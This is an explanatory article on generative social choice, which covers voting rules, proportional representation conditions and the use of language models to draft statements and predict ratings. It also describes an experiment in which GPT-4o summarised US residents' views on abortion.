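# Generative social choice: predicting with language models what a population would approve, and the limits of its legitimacy

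## What social choice theory does and what a language model adds

Generative social choice is a way of making group decisions on open-ended questions, such as what a country's abortion policy should be. It combines social choice theory, the mathematical study of rules that turn individual preferences into a collective decision, with large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. A language model writes new options and predicts how people would judge options they have never seen. A voting rule then chooses among the options, using the predictions in place of votes. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) introduced and named the approach. Related proposals would give each citizen an AI representative that votes as that person would, or train AI systems to act in ways a simulated public would approve of.

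### Voting rules

The voting theory behind generative social choice goes back to eighteenth-century France, where Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda argued over how to count votes. Economists took the subject up again in the twentieth century, and the basic setting has hardly changed since. A group chooses from a list of options, and each member casts a ballot, which might be a cross next to one option, a full ranking or a set of grades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* defines a voting rule as a function that takes everybody's ballots and returns a group decision.

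There is a strong case for majority rule when voters choose between two options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is then the only rule that works for every possible set of votes, treats all voters alike and both options alike, and responds in the right direction when voters change sides.

Voting can run into problems with only three options. In *A mathematical view of the will of the people*, von Stengel (2019) imagined nine voters choosing between staying in the European Union (Remain), leaving with a negotiated agreement (Deal) and leaving without one (No Deal).

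| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Remain | Deal | No Deal |
| 3 | No Deal | Deal | Remain |
| 1 | Deal | Remain | No Deal |
| 1 | Deal | No Deal | Remain |

If only first choices count, as in British parliamentary elections, Remain wins with four votes to three and two. If the options are compared in pairs, as Condorcet proposed, Deal wins, beating Remain by five votes to four and No Deal by six to three. Borda's method gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, and Deal wins again, with 11 points to Remain's 9 and No Deal's 7. The ballots are the same in all three counts. The winner changes because few voters rank Deal first but most rank it second, and the rules give different weight to second choices.

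Something close to this happened with real voters. In late 2018 YouGov asked 20,910 people in Britain to rank the same three outcomes and used a statistical model to estimate the result in each parliamentary constituency. The Deal led on first choices in two of the 632 constituencies but won in about 370 when the outcomes were compared head-to-head.

Pairwise comparison does not always produce a winner. Suppose a third of a group ranks x above y above z, another third ranks y above z above x, and the rest rank z above x above y. Two-thirds then prefer x to y, two-thirds prefer y to z, and two-thirds prefer z to x, so every option loses to another. Arrow's impossibility theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the mid-twentieth century, generalises this problem. It shows that with three or more options, no method of combining rankings into a collective ranking satisfies five conditions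 that each look reasonable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most theorists no longer read the theorem as a verdict on democracy. They instead ask which of the conditions a given rule meets.

### Electing a committee

Some decisions require several winners, such as electing a parliament, drawing up a shortlist, or choosing films for a long flight. Approval ballots suit these decisions well because voters only have to mark every candidate they find acceptable. The obvious way to fill k seats is to choose the k candidates with the most approvals.

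That method can shut out a large minority. Suppose 100 people elect a committee of five, and 51 of them approve one set of five candidates while the other 49 approve five others. The first set wins every seat. *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) used a case of this kind to motivate a minimum standard of fairness. If n voters share k seats equally, there is one seat for every n/k voters, so a group of that size with a candidate in common has a claim to representation. A committee provides justified representation unless some group of at least n/k voters all approve the same candidate but none of them approves any committee member. In the example n/k is 20, so the 49 voters form such a group and the committee fails the standard.

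Greedy approval voting, a simple procedure, always passes this test. It elects the candidate with the most approvals, sets aside everyone who approved that candidate, and repeats the count among the remaining voters. Here it elects one candidate from the majority's list, sets aside 51 voters, and then elects one from the minority's list. To see why it works in general, suppose the procedure ignored a group of n/k voters who all approve a candidate c. Those voters would remain in every round, so c would always have at least n/k supporters. Since c never won, each round's winner must have had at least as many supporters, so each round removed at least n/k voters. After k rounds, all n voters would have been removed, including the supposedly ignored group, which is a contradiction.

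The standard is low, since a group counts as represented as soon as one member approves of one winner, even if the other members approve of none. Greedy approval voting can meet it with odd results. Aziz and colleagues describe 100 voters filling three seats, of whom 98 approve both a and b, one approves only c and one approves only d. The procedure elects either a or b, then gives the other two seats to c and d. Aziz and colleagues also define a stronger version, under which larger groups with more candidates in common can claim more than one seat.

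The mathematics also works when the candidates are not people. Fish and colleagues use statements, which are short texts that people can rate, as the candidates, and a small set of statements, called a slate, as the committee. Their fairness condition, balanced justified representation, is related to the one above but is stricter and applies to voters who give ratings instead of approvals.

### Two obstacles

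All the rules so far start from a finished list of options, so whoever writes that list decides which outcomes are possible. The standard example is the 2016 referendum on British membership of the European Union. The UK Parliament's *European Union Referendum Act 2015* (2015) set the question and its two answers, "Remain a member of the European Union" and "Leave the European Union". Fish and colleagues describe this as a choice between the status quo and a clean break, and observe that voters could not pick an intermediate option, even though one might have had far more support.

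Their description is slightly inaccurate because the ballot offered "Leave" without saying how, which combined the clean break with milder versions of leaving. Albert Weale wrote that "Leave was never one alternative" in *Why Leavers should favour a second referendum* (LSE Brexit, 2018).

The suggestion about support is also less certain than it looks. What UK Thinks' *If you had to choose one outcome* (2019) collects five YouGov polls from March to September 2019 that did offer a middle option, leaving the EU while staying in the single market and customs union. Between 12 and 18 per cent chose it, against 33 to 37 per cent for a new referendum and a vote to remain. But these polls recorded only first choices, and a compromise does badly on those, as the nine voters showed. Listing the missing option would have let people vote for it, but whether it won would still have depended on the counting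 rule.

A different problem arises when new options can appear after people have voted, because nobody has voted on them. Asking everyone again each time is slow, and with thousands of possible wordings it is infeasible. It also comes too late, because a drafter needs some idea of what people would like before deciding which texts to write. Fish and colleagues call this the problem of extrapolating preferences, that is, working out a person's judgment of something new from what that person said earlier.

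### Polis

Polis, an online platform whose development began in 2012, came closest to dealing with both problems before language models arrived. An organiser poses an open question. Participants write short statements in reply and vote agree, disagree or pass on one another's statements. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023) explains how the software processes the votes. The software arranges them in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It compresses the table into a two-dimensional map on which people with similar voting records appear near one another, and sorts them into opinion groups. It then picks out the statements that best distinguish each group and those that find support in every group.

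In 2018, about 2,000 of the 65,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, took part in a Polis conversation about how to improve the area. That is around 3 per cent, whereas such exercises typically draw 0.1 to 0.3 per cent. The town was deeply divided over national politics, yet residents agreed on traffic, development and internet access. The governments of Taiwan, Singapore and Finland have adopted the platform, and Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, credit it with directly affecting legislation. Both papers come at least partly from the people who run Polis, so their account of its use is more reliable than their judgment of its influence.

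Polis lets participants add options as they go, so the list is not fixed. But Polis does not write options itself, so if no participant writes down a compromise that two groups could both accept, nobody can vote on it.

The table is also mostly empty, since each person votes on only a few statements. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, trace how related systems fill the gaps. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, estimates how person u would rate note n with the formula

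v(u,n) = m + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

where m is the same for everyone, i(u) and f(u) belong to the person, and i(n) and f(n) belong to the note. The algorithm searches for the values that best reproduce the ratings it already has, then uses them to estimate the missing ones. For a half-empty column this works. A note that nobody has rated is another matter, because there are no ratings from which to estimate i(n) and f(n), and a freshly written statement is always in that position.

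### What a language model adds

A language model is an artificial neural network trained on enormous quantities of text to predict how a text continues. A user gives it some text, called the prompt, and the model produces a likely continuation. Many tasks can take this form. If the prompt contains two opposing opinions on abortion and a request for a statement that both writers could accept, a plausible continuation is such a statement, so the model can supply options that nobody put on the list.

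Prediction works in much the same way. The prompt contains one person's earlier responses, such as survey answers and ratings of a few statements, followed by a new statement and a request to predict her rating. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, including each possible rating, so the output can be a distribution over ratings or a single guess. The model works from the new statement's wording, so no one needs to have voted on it. Fish and colleagues call the model in this role a "proxy for the participant". Earlier work on virtual democracy predicted people's votes with simpler algorithms, but only over a fixed set of options.

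Fish and colleagues think language models can overcome both obstacles. Small's team, writing in the same year, was warier. They ordered possible uses for Polis from the most feasible and least risky to the speculative and high-risk, and put predicting votes last. They also warned that models can be biased and make things up, and wanted people to keep evaluating the models' output.

### Accuracy, fairness and authority

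Three questions about any such system are easy to confuse but have to be answered separately: whether the prediction is right, whether the aggregation is fair, and whether the result binds anyone.

A model could fill in the ballots in the earlier example of 100 voters and five seats. If it predicts every ballot correctly and the organisers choose the five most approved candidates, 49 voters get no candidate they approve of. If the organisers use greedy approval voting but the model wrongly predicts that those 49 share the majority's tastes, they may still get none. The proof of justified representation still holds, but it applies to the predicted ballots, because the procedure receives no others.

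Even when real people vote, the legal force of the result depends on the statute that provides for the vote, and better counting cannot supply it. The 2016 referendum on EU membership involved no prediction and used majority rule on a two-way question. Yet the justices held by eight to three, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary* (2017), that ministers could not give notice of withdrawal without an Act of Parliament. Parliament had provided for the vote but had not said what should follow from it. Until Parliament acted, the court wrote, the referendum's force was "political rather than legal". By contrast, the Act for the 2011 referendum on the parliamentary voting system required the minister to bring the new system into force if voters approved it and to repeal the provision if they did not.

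Legitimacy involves more than legal force. Political philosophers use the word to mean the right to make binding decisions. Perceived legitimacy means only that people accept those decisions, which a survey can measure. People may accept the result of a secretly rigged count or reject a result that had the right to bind them. Revel and Pénigaud focus on the question of standing, and would let collective judgments drawn from AI predictions inform a public but not bind it. Even if every participant rated a slate highly, that would not settle who, if anyone, had the right to enact it.

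## The theory of generative social choice

Social choice theorists prove properties of voting rules, but nobody can prove much about what a large language model will write. Fish and colleagues therefore first assume that the model answers certain requests perfectly, and prove what a voting process would then guarantee. They then test how close a real model comes to perfect answers, using a survey of US residents about abortion.

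The proofs remain valid when a new model comes out, and every improvement in the models brings practice closer to what the proofs assume. Failures also become easier to trace. If the result leaves a group out, either the process would have done so even with perfect answers or the model's answers were wrong, and the two faults need different repairs. A chatbot's summary of what 100 people think might be excellent, but it has no stated standard to meet, so members of a group it leaves out cannot show that it failed one. Fish and colleagues want the designers of AI-assisted voting rules to defend them with axioms, the formal fairness conditions that theorists apply to ordinary voting rules. They do not think it is enough for a rule to take everybody's input and treat it alike.

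### Two kinds of query

The setting has n people, a universe of all well-formed statements on the topic, and a number k of statements to choose. Each person has a rating for every statement in the universe, including those nobody has written yet. The process takes only the list of people and k as input and obtains everything else through queries.

A discriminative query, DISC(i, α), returns u_i(α), the rating that person i would give to statement α.

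A generative query is a request for a new statement that suits a given set of people, S. A statement's score is the r-th highest rating that the people in S would give it, and GEN(S, r) returns the statement with the highest score in the universe of statements. The number r controls how broad the appeal has to be. If S has 20 members and r is 20, only the lowest rating counts, so the query returns something that everyone can tolerate. If r is 1, only the highest rating counts, so the query may return a statement that one person loves and the other 19 strongly dislike.

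A small example helps here. Six people rate statements from 0 to 6, and only three statements are possible.

| Person | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 | 5 | 3 |

With r = 6, the generative query returns C, because its lowest rating is 3, while A's is 0 and B's is 1. With r = 3, it returns A or B, because each has a third-highest rating of 5, while C's is 3.

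The discriminative query is easier to believe in than the generative query because researchers can test it by asking the person. A perfect generative query has to find the best of all possible texts, and nobody can confirm that a real model has found it.

### Balanced justified representation

The fairness condition that Fish and colleagues aim for is balanced justified representation, or BJR. A slate satisfies it if there is a way to match every person i to one statement on the slate, written ω(i), so that each statement gets n/k people (rounded up or down) and no group S, statement α and threshold θ meet all of these conditions:

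- S contains at least n/k people.
- u_i(α) ≥ θ for everyone in S.
- u_i(ω(i)) < θ for everyone in S.

In words, a group has a legitimate complaint if it is large enough to deserve a statement, its members would all rate the same statement α at θ or higher, and each was assigned a statement they rate below θ. BJR rules out all such complaints. Because α can be any statement in the universe, a slate can fail BJR because of a statement nobody has thought of.

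In the example n/k is 3. Suppose the slate contains C twice, which the definition permits. Everyone then has a statement they rate 3. But persons 1 to 3 all rate A at least 5, and they are enough people to claim a statement, so the slate fails. Comparing average ratings would not reveal this, since A and C both average exactly 3 across the six people. The only slate that passes is A and B, because persons 1 to 3 would have a complaint against any slate without A, and persons 4 to 6 would have one against any slate without B.

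Fish and colleagues use two small cases to explain why they added a new condition, BJR, to the several already in the literature on committees. In one, three people choose a slate of three statements. Two of them like α and α′, and the third likes β and β′. The slate α, β, β′ satisfies ordinary justified representation because everyone likes something on it, yet two-thirds of the people get only one-third of the slate. BJR rejects this slate because each statement can represent only one person here, so one of the two who like α must be represented by β or β′.

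The other case concerns stronger conditions that add up a person's ratings across the whole slate. Suppose two people are choosing two statements. Each rates their own favourite 3 and the other's favourite 0, and both rate each of two blander statements 2. The bland pair gives each person a total of 4 and the favourites give each 3, so the conditions that add up ratings require the bland pair, while BJR requires the favourites. Fish and colleagues think of a statement as expressing a whole viewpoint, and want each person to have one that fits closely. Adding up ratings would lead to vague, inoffensive slates, which are of little use for finding out what people think. The researchers concede that other choices would have been reasonable, and a city choosing five park projects might well prefer to add up ratings.

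BJR also has weaknesses. Like ordinary justified representation, it lets one satisfied member defeat a whole group's complaint. Its common threshold also assumes that people use the rating scale in the same way. If person 3 rates strictly and gives A a 4 where others would give it a 5, the group's claim to A weakens although nobody's opinion has changed.

Without the threshold, a group would have a complaint whenever all its members preferred some other statement to the one they got, and there may then be no slate free of complaints. This happens because of the kind of cycle that Condorcet found. Suppose the first of three people rates X, Y and Z at 2, 0 and 1, the second at 1, 2 and 0, and the third at 0, 1 and 2. Three more people have the same pattern of tastes over three other statements, and the six must choose a slate of three, so two people are enough to claim a statement. One of the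 trios gets at most one of its own statements. If that is X, the second and third people both prefer Y. If it is Y or Z, a different pair has the same kind of complaint. BJR doesn't count these complaints. In the case of X, the second person already rates X at 1, which is as high as the third person rates Y, so no threshold is above both their ratings of X without also being above one of their ratings of Y.

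### Process 1

The procedure that achieves BJR, which Fish and colleagues call Process 1, is short. It starts with everyone in a pool and repeats these steps k times:

1. Run a generative query on the pool with r = n/k, and add the resulting statement to the slate.
2. Run a discriminative query for each person in the pool to get their rating of that statement.
3. Match the n/k people with the highest ratings to the statement, and take them out of the pool.

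In the six-person example, the first generative query has r = 3 and returns A or B. If it returns A, persons 1, 2 and 3 leave the pool because they rate A highest. Among persons 4, 5 and 6, the third-highest rating is 0 for A, 5 for B and 3 for C, so the second query returns B. The slate is then A and B, and everyone rates at least one of them 5 or higher.

The procedure resembles greedy approval voting, but it removes a fixed share of the people in each round instead of everyone who likes the winner, so a large camp can win more than one seat. In the earlier example of 51 voters against 49, greedy approval voting had removed every voter once each side had one of the five seats. Process 1 removes 20 people at a time, so each camp gets two seats, and the fifth goes to the remaining 11 people from one side and nine from the other.

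To prove that Process 1 satisfies BJR, suppose that a group of at least n/k people all rate a statement α at θ or higher. Everyone eventually leaves the pool, so consider the first round in which a member of the group leaves. The whole group is still in the pool when that round begins. The generative query returns the statement with the greatest n/k-th highest rating in the pool, and α is available, so the winner's n/k-th highest rating is also at least θ. The people who leave in that round are the ones who rate the winner highest, so they all rate it at least θ. At least one of them belongs to the group, and BJR is violated only if every member of the group rates their assigned statement below θ.

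The process also needs few queries, at least in theory. For 100 people and a slate of five, it makes at most 300 discriminative queries (100 in the first round, 80 in the next, and so on) and five generative queries, which are the only hard part.

### When a prompt cannot hold everyone

Each generative query in Process 1 covers everybody in the pool, so the prompt must contain enough information about each person to work out their tastes. This can easily take hundreds of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) per person. GPT-4o, which Fish and colleagues used, accepted at most 128,000 tokens, enough for only a few hundred people. They therefore asked what happens if each generative query may cover only t people.

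Fish and colleagues prove that no process can guarantee BJR when t is at most (n/k)(1 − 1/k), however many queries it makes. For 100 people and five statements, that limit is 16. Suppose one statement pleases everybody, and every set of up to 16 people also has a niche statement that pleases only them. A query about 16 people can then return their niche statement, which pleases them as much as the universal one does, so the universal statement may never turn up. Five niche statements please at most 80 people. The other 20 or more would all like the universal statement, and 20 people are enough to claim a statement, so BJR fails.

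Raising t to n/k, here 20 people, makes BJR possible again, but only by brute force. The process can run a query on each of the about 5 × 10²⁰ sets of 20 people and keep the statement that does best in the whole pool.

A cleverer search would not help in the worst case. Even if each query can cover an eighth of the population, any process that makes fewer than (2/k) × e^(n/12k) generative queries fails on some population. For 10,000 people (n) and ten statements (k), that is about 3 × 10³⁵ queries.

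The construction behind this result again hides popular statements among niche ones. It divides the 10,000 people at random into five camps of about 2,000, each with a statement that pleases the whole camp and nobody else, and adds niche statements for every possible set of 500 people. A query about 1,250 people will usually include about 250 from each camp, so a niche statement that pleases 500 of them beats every camp's statement. A query would return a camp's statement only if it contained about twice as many members of that camp as expected by chance, which almost never happens. The process therefore selects ten niche statements, which together please at most 5,000 people. At least 5,000 others are spread over the five camps, so at least one camp has 1,000 members with no statement they like, and 1,000 people are enough to claim one.

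The formula matters only for large populations. For 100 people and ten statements it gives less than one query, so it rules nothing out. Fish and colleagues also acknowledge that their populations are contrived. Real opinions have some structure, and it is hard to imagine a topic on which any 500 people picked at random would all agree with a statement that everyone else rejects.

The VC dimension, a measure of complexity from the theory of machine learning, makes "some structure" precise. It is the largest number d for which there could be d people such that every subset of them, from nobody to all d, is exactly the set who rate some statement at or above some threshold. Suppose opinions lie on a line from left to right, and people rate a statement lower the further it is from their own position. The people who rate a statement at or above a threshold are then those on one stretch of the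 line. For any two people at different points, there are stretches that contain both, only the left one, only the right one, or neither. But with three people at different points, no stretch contains the outer two without the one in the middle, so the VC dimension is 2. The contrived populations have an enormous VC dimension, because for almost any subset of people there is a statement that they and no one else rate highly.

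Opinions that vary along three dimensions, such as economic, social and religious views, have a VC dimension of 4 if ratings again fall with distance. Even with no assumption about opinions at all, the length of the statements imposes a limit. If English has fewer than a million words, Fish and colleagues calculate, the VC dimension is at most about 20 for each word in a statement. (Strictly the limit is slightly higher, because one statement can pick out several different subsets at different thresholds.)

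Process 2 takes advantage of this. In each round it draws a random sample of the population, sets aside those whom it has already matched, and runs the generative query on the others. It still runs discriminative queries on everyone left in the pool. When the VC dimension is low, a large enough random sample is a faithful miniature of the population. For all statements and thresholds at once, the share of supporters in the sample is close to the share in the population, so a statement that does well in the sample does well outside it. Process 2 leaves a margin for the small differences by matching slightly fewer than n/k people in each round. It satisfies BJR with probability at least 1 − p if the sample size is of the order of

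k⁴ × (d + log(k/p)).

The population size n does not appear in the formula, so Fish and colleagues conclude that the process could scale to a national audience even with a model that accepts only a limited prompt.

The formula requires a very large sample. With five statements, a VC dimension of 4 and a failure probability of one in a million, it gives about 12,000. The proof multiplies this by 16, which makes 194,000 people, and then by a further constant that it does not calculate but that has to be well above 1. Sampling was needed to fit the input into a prompt, and a sample this large is far too big for that. If the population is less than twice the size of the sample, the proof's version of the process includes everybody. Worst-case bounds are often very pessimistic, and a random sample of a few hundred may well be good enough in practice, but the theorem does not establish this, so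 it would have to be tested by experiment.

### Word limits and imperfect answers

Everything so far assumes perfect answers, and a single poor one can break BJR. Suppose that in the six-person example the first generative query returns C by mistake. Because everyone rates C the same, Process 1 might match persons 1, 2 and 3 to it and then choose B for the rest. Persons 1 to 3 would then have a statement they rate 3, when they could all have had one they rate at least 5.

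Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, repair this and also let the organiser limit the length of the slate in words. If only the number of statements is fixed, five statements might be five sentences or five pages. With a word limit, the process can divide the space between a few long statements and many short ones. Each person in effect controls an equal share of the words. If 100 people share a limit of 200 words, each controls two, so including a 30-word statement takes the shares of 15 people.

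Cost BJR adapts BJR to account for the length of statements. With n people and a budget of B words, a statement of c words must represent cn/B people, and a group can complain only if it has at least that many members for the statement it wants. Suppose there are ten people and a budget of 100 words, and nine people hold one opinion while one holds the opposite. A slate with ten words for each side would give everyone a statement, but a reader would think opinion was evenly split. Cost BJR rejects that slate because ten words can represent only one person, so the majority view must get 90 words.

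The generative query changes too. It now takes a set of people, a rating level and a word limit, and returns the statement within the limit that the largest number of those people rate at or above that level. Boehmer and colleagues describe the model's mistakes with four numbers:

- β is the largest error in a predicted rating.
- γ is the share of the possible supporters that a generated statement actually attracts. If the best statement would have 20 supporters and γ is 0.8, the query returns one with at least 16.
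- δ is the number of levels by which those supporters' ratings may fall short of the level requested.
- μ allows for wasted words. If the limit is 50 words and μ is 0.9, the generated statement only has to compete with the best ones of up to 45 words. Boehmer and colleagues included this because GPT-4o tended to write less than it was allowed.

When the answers are perfect, β and δ are 0, and γ and μ are 1. The mistaken C in the example corresponds to δ = 2, because three people who could have had a 5 got a 3.

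The new process works down from the top of the rating scale. At each level it tries different word limits, generates statements, and uses predicted ratings to find each statement's supporters. If a statement has enough supporters at that level for its length, the process adds it to the slate and removes the required number of supporters from the pool. If no statement at any length has enough, the process moves down a level. A mediocre compromise like C can therefore be added only after the process has looked for better options.

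The process has to be more thorough when predictions can be wrong. Suppose some people would rate a statement 5, but their predicted rating is 4. At level 5, the statement seems to have no supporters, and at level 4, a simple version of the process would only generate statements aimed at level 4. At each level, the thorough version also generates statements aimed at all the higher levels. It also tries every word limit, so it takes considerably more computation.

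Boehmer and colleagues prove that cost BJR still holds for this version, with two kinds of slack. A group has a guaranteed claim only if it is 1/(γμ) times as large as it would otherwise need to be, and its members' ratings may fall short of the threshold by as much as 2β + δ. The rating error β counts twice because predictions that are too low can delay a good statement until the process has moved down β levels, and a prediction that is too high can match a person to a statement they rate β lower than predicted.

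With β = 1, δ = 1, γ = 0.8 and μ = 0.9, which would be a respectable performance, the slack in ratings is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3 levels. The group has to be 1/(0.8 × 0.9) = 1.39 times the usual size, so a 30-word statement requires 21 people instead of 15. If ratings run from 1 to 6 and all 21 would give the same statement a 6, the theorem guarantees that at least one of them has a statement they rate 3 or better. If they would all give it a 4, the theorem guarantees only a rating of 1 or better, which every statement meets.

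That is not much protection, and β is hard to keep small because it bounds the worst error over every person and every statement, however accurate the model is on average. If a model is nearly always right but occasionally three levels off, β is 3. The slack is then at least six levels on a six-level scale, which leaves no guarantee.

Boehmer and colleagues prove that no process can guarantee a slack in ratings below 2β + δ, so a better algorithm could not reduce it. The case of β = 1 and δ = 1 shows why. Some group could have had a statement that its members rate 4, but the generative query may return one they rate 3. The discriminative query may then report both that 3 and a 1 as a 2. The two statements now look the same, so any process can end up giving the group a statement it rates 1, three levels below what it could have had.

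The result on group size is slightly less tight. No process can get the factor down to (1/μ) × w/(wγ + 1), where w is the number of statements on the slate. With the same error values, this is 1.11 for five statements and 1.31 for 20, and it approaches 1.39 as the slate grows, so there may be room for improvement on short slates. Boehmer and colleagues close the gap for the special case where all statements count equally toward the slate's size limit and the organiser knows γ and μ.

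Typical results should be better than the worst case, and in simulations they were. Boehmer and colleagues created 60 artificial people with random positions on five issues, so that they could calculate perfect answers and then add errors deliberately. With no errors, neither the simple nor the thorough version ever violated cost BJR. With fairly small errors (β and δ at 1, γ and μ at 0.85), the thorough version violated it in 45 of 100 runs and the simple one in 65, though by much less than the theorem allows. The simulated people had far tidier opinions than real people do. Boehmer and colleagues also built a working system, PROSE, to try the process on real comments.

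### Doing without the perfect generative query

In much of the theoretical work published in 2026, researchers try to avoid the generative query in its original form. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) call that query "much harder to implement" than their own, which only draws a random statement from a fixed distribution. Any language model can implement their query, because the distribution could be the model's responses to a given prompt.

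Chooi and colleagues also look for one statement that represents common ground, whereas Fish and colleagues wanted a slate of differing views. Their fairness condition is the proportional veto core, which Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. A group with 30 per cent of the people can veto a statement if its members all prefer the same alternatives to it and those make up more than 70 per cent of the total. A group with 60 per cent needs to agree on only a little over 40 per cent. The core consists of the statements that no group can veto. Since the number of possible statements may be infinite, Chooi and colleagues measure these percentages of alternatives by how often the distribution produces each statement, and they add a tolerance ε to the percentage that a group needs.

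One way to find such a statement is to draw a batch from the distribution, then repeatedly pick a person at random and remove that person's least favourite of the remaining statements until only one is left. A batch of roughly 1/ε² statements is enough however large the population, and in the worst case no method can use substantially fewer. For a tolerance of 0.1 and a 95 per cent chance of success, the formula in the proof gives about 10,800 statements and almost as many questions. Many of those questions would require a person to find the worst of several thousand statements, so in practice a model would have to answer for them. A batch of 30 already contains an acceptable statement with 95 per cent probability, and the rest of the effort goes into identifying it.

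Far smaller batches worked in simulation. Chooi and colleagues had a language model play 100 voters, drew 20 of the voters and 20 of their statements, and applied a veto rule. On each of six topics, the winner needed an average tolerance of at most 0.0014 to escape every veto. They also asked GPT to write a compromise, which worked fairly well for a mixed population but badly for a lopsided one. When all the voters were conservatives and the topic was abortion, a compromise written from the 20 statements needed a tolerance of 0.23, worse than the 0.18 for a statement picked at random. The voters were simulated, so the experiment cannot settle what real conservatives would accept, but it does give a reason to keep a voting rule in the process rather than leave the compromise to the model's judgment.

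The drawback of the easier query is that the results depend on the distribution of the model's outputs. Chooi and colleagues imagine a model that writes neutral summaries 99 per cent of the time and otherwise insults a minority. A small minority can veto the insult because it is so rare. If the model produced insults half the time, the minority would need to make up about half the population to veto them. The choice of prompt can therefore shift power between groups, much as the wording of a ballot does. Chooi and colleagues say that voters would have to find the distribution broadly acceptable.

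*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) also aims to produce a single statement, but it applies social choice while the model is writing. To make the statement fair, it treats the selection of each token as a collective decision instead of holding a vote on finished drafts.

*Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) considers a chatbot that consults simulated members of the public before it answers a contentious question, such as whether to have compulsory military service. A generative query needs many model calls, and a user will not wait for them, so the paper uses the simulated people's own replies as the candidates. Its procedure gives each simulated person an equal budget and gradually lowers a rating threshold. It selects a reply as soon as the people who rate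 it above the threshold have enough combined budget to buy it.

This satisfies a version of a condition called PJR+, which entitles larger groups to several places. Suppose a group is entitled to three of ten places and all its members would give some omitted reply at least a certain rating. Then at least three of the chosen replies must get that rating or higher from someone in the group. If people's tastes share a common mathematical structure, it is enough to simulate a random sample of the population and consult a handful of the simulated people for each question. The sample's size grows only with the logarithm of the population. Without the generative query, however, the procedure has the same weakness as Polis, because it cannot select a compromise that none of the simulated people offers. The chatbot may still write one when it combines the replies into an answer, but Kraiczy and colleagues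 leave that step to future work. Their guarantee for the real population also weakens as the simulations become less like the people they represent, and their experiments measured representation only among the simulations.

An organiser may be able to find a fair committee without collecting ballots. In *Learning Proportional Committees from Violation Feedback*, Connor (2026) studies an organiser who proposes a committee and waits for objections. A group objects by naming a candidate whom all its members approve and whose omission violates PJR+. The organiser includes every named candidate in all later proposals. Connor proves that at most k proposals can fail, regardless of the number of voters or candidates.

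The reason is easiest to see for groups that are entitled to one seat and approve nobody on the committee. A new group of this kind cannot share a member with an earlier one, because that member would already approve the candidate the earlier group named. The groups therefore don't overlap, and since each contains at least n/k people, there can be at most k of them. For a slate of five, the organiser would face at most five rejections.

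Connor works with approval ballots and a fixed list of candidates, and assumes that a group with a justified objection will always raise it. This assumption is strong for generated statements, because the group would first have to think of the statement that the slate lacks. Fish and colleagues suggest letting participants check a finished slate, and avoid this problem by testing the slate only against statements that the participants have written.

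## Testing generative social choice with real participants

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues surveyed 100 US residents about abortion and used GPT-4o to write five statements representing their views. They then asked another 100 people how well those statements captured their own opinions. They recruited both samples through Prolific, an online panel, and balanced them by gender and 2020 presidential vote, though both were younger than the country's population. They discarded a handful of responses from each survey that looked careless or machine-written, including one containing a notice that its author had reached the free limit on GPT-4o.

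The first 100 people answered four open questions, such as where their beliefs about abortion came from, and summed up their position in three sentences. They then rated five example statements, which GPT-4o had written beforehand, and explained each rating. The scale ran from 0 ("very poorly") through 3 ("well") to 6 ("exceptionally").

### Predicting a rating

For each discriminative query, GPT-4o received one participant's written answers and ratings along with the new statement. The answers showed what the person thought, and the earlier ratings showed how strictly she used the scale. Fish and colleagues averaged the seven possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each. If it gave equal chances to a 4 and a 5, the prediction was 4.5. Process 1 has to pick the 20 people with the highest ratings, and whole-number predictions would produce many ties.

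To measure accuracy, the researchers hid one of each participant's five ratings, gave the model the other four and asked it to predict the missing one. They repeated this for every participant and example statement, making 500 predictions with an average error of 0.93 points. When two true ratings differed, the predictions put them in the right order 86.7 per cent of the time, while a constant guess would have scored 50 per cent. The order was rarely wrong when the true ratings were more than one step apart.

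Process 1 depends mainly on getting the order of people right, since in each round it ranks them by their predicted ratings of one statement. When two people rated the same statement differently, the model correctly predicted who rated it higher 83.3 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the model had learned something about individuals, because knowing which statements are popular does not help predict which of two people will rate a given statement higher.

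The test was easier than it looks, however, because two of the five example statements were pro-choice and people's ratings of them had a correlation of 0.88. When either was the hidden statement, the prompt included the person's rating of the other, and copying that rating would have worked well. Fish and colleagues compare GPT-4o with a constant guess but not with a copying rule, so it is unclear how much the written answers improved the predictions. The test is also better evidence about variations on familiar positions than about a compromise nobody has proposed, which is what generative social choice is supposed to find.

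### Writing the statements

The generative query was harder to build. The researchers first gave GPT-4o summaries of everyone's views and asked it for the statement the query requires. The number of people the statement was supposed to please had little effect on what the model wrote. It could write a good statement for a group of like-minded people but could not identify such a group from the summaries.

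Fish and colleagues therefore drew 50 points at random from the summaries, such as a particular reason for opposing abortion, and had GPT-4o rate how closely each participant's views matched each point. They then used standard clustering methods to group participants with similar ratings. GPT-4o wrote a statement for each group, with instructions to satisfy the group's least satisfied member as far as possible.

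Each round produced several candidate statements in this way. Discriminative queries predicted how everyone still in the pool would rate them, and the candidate whose n/k-th highest rating was greatest went on the slate. Losing candidates stayed available for later rounds. One statement on the final slate was generated in the first round but not chosen until the third.

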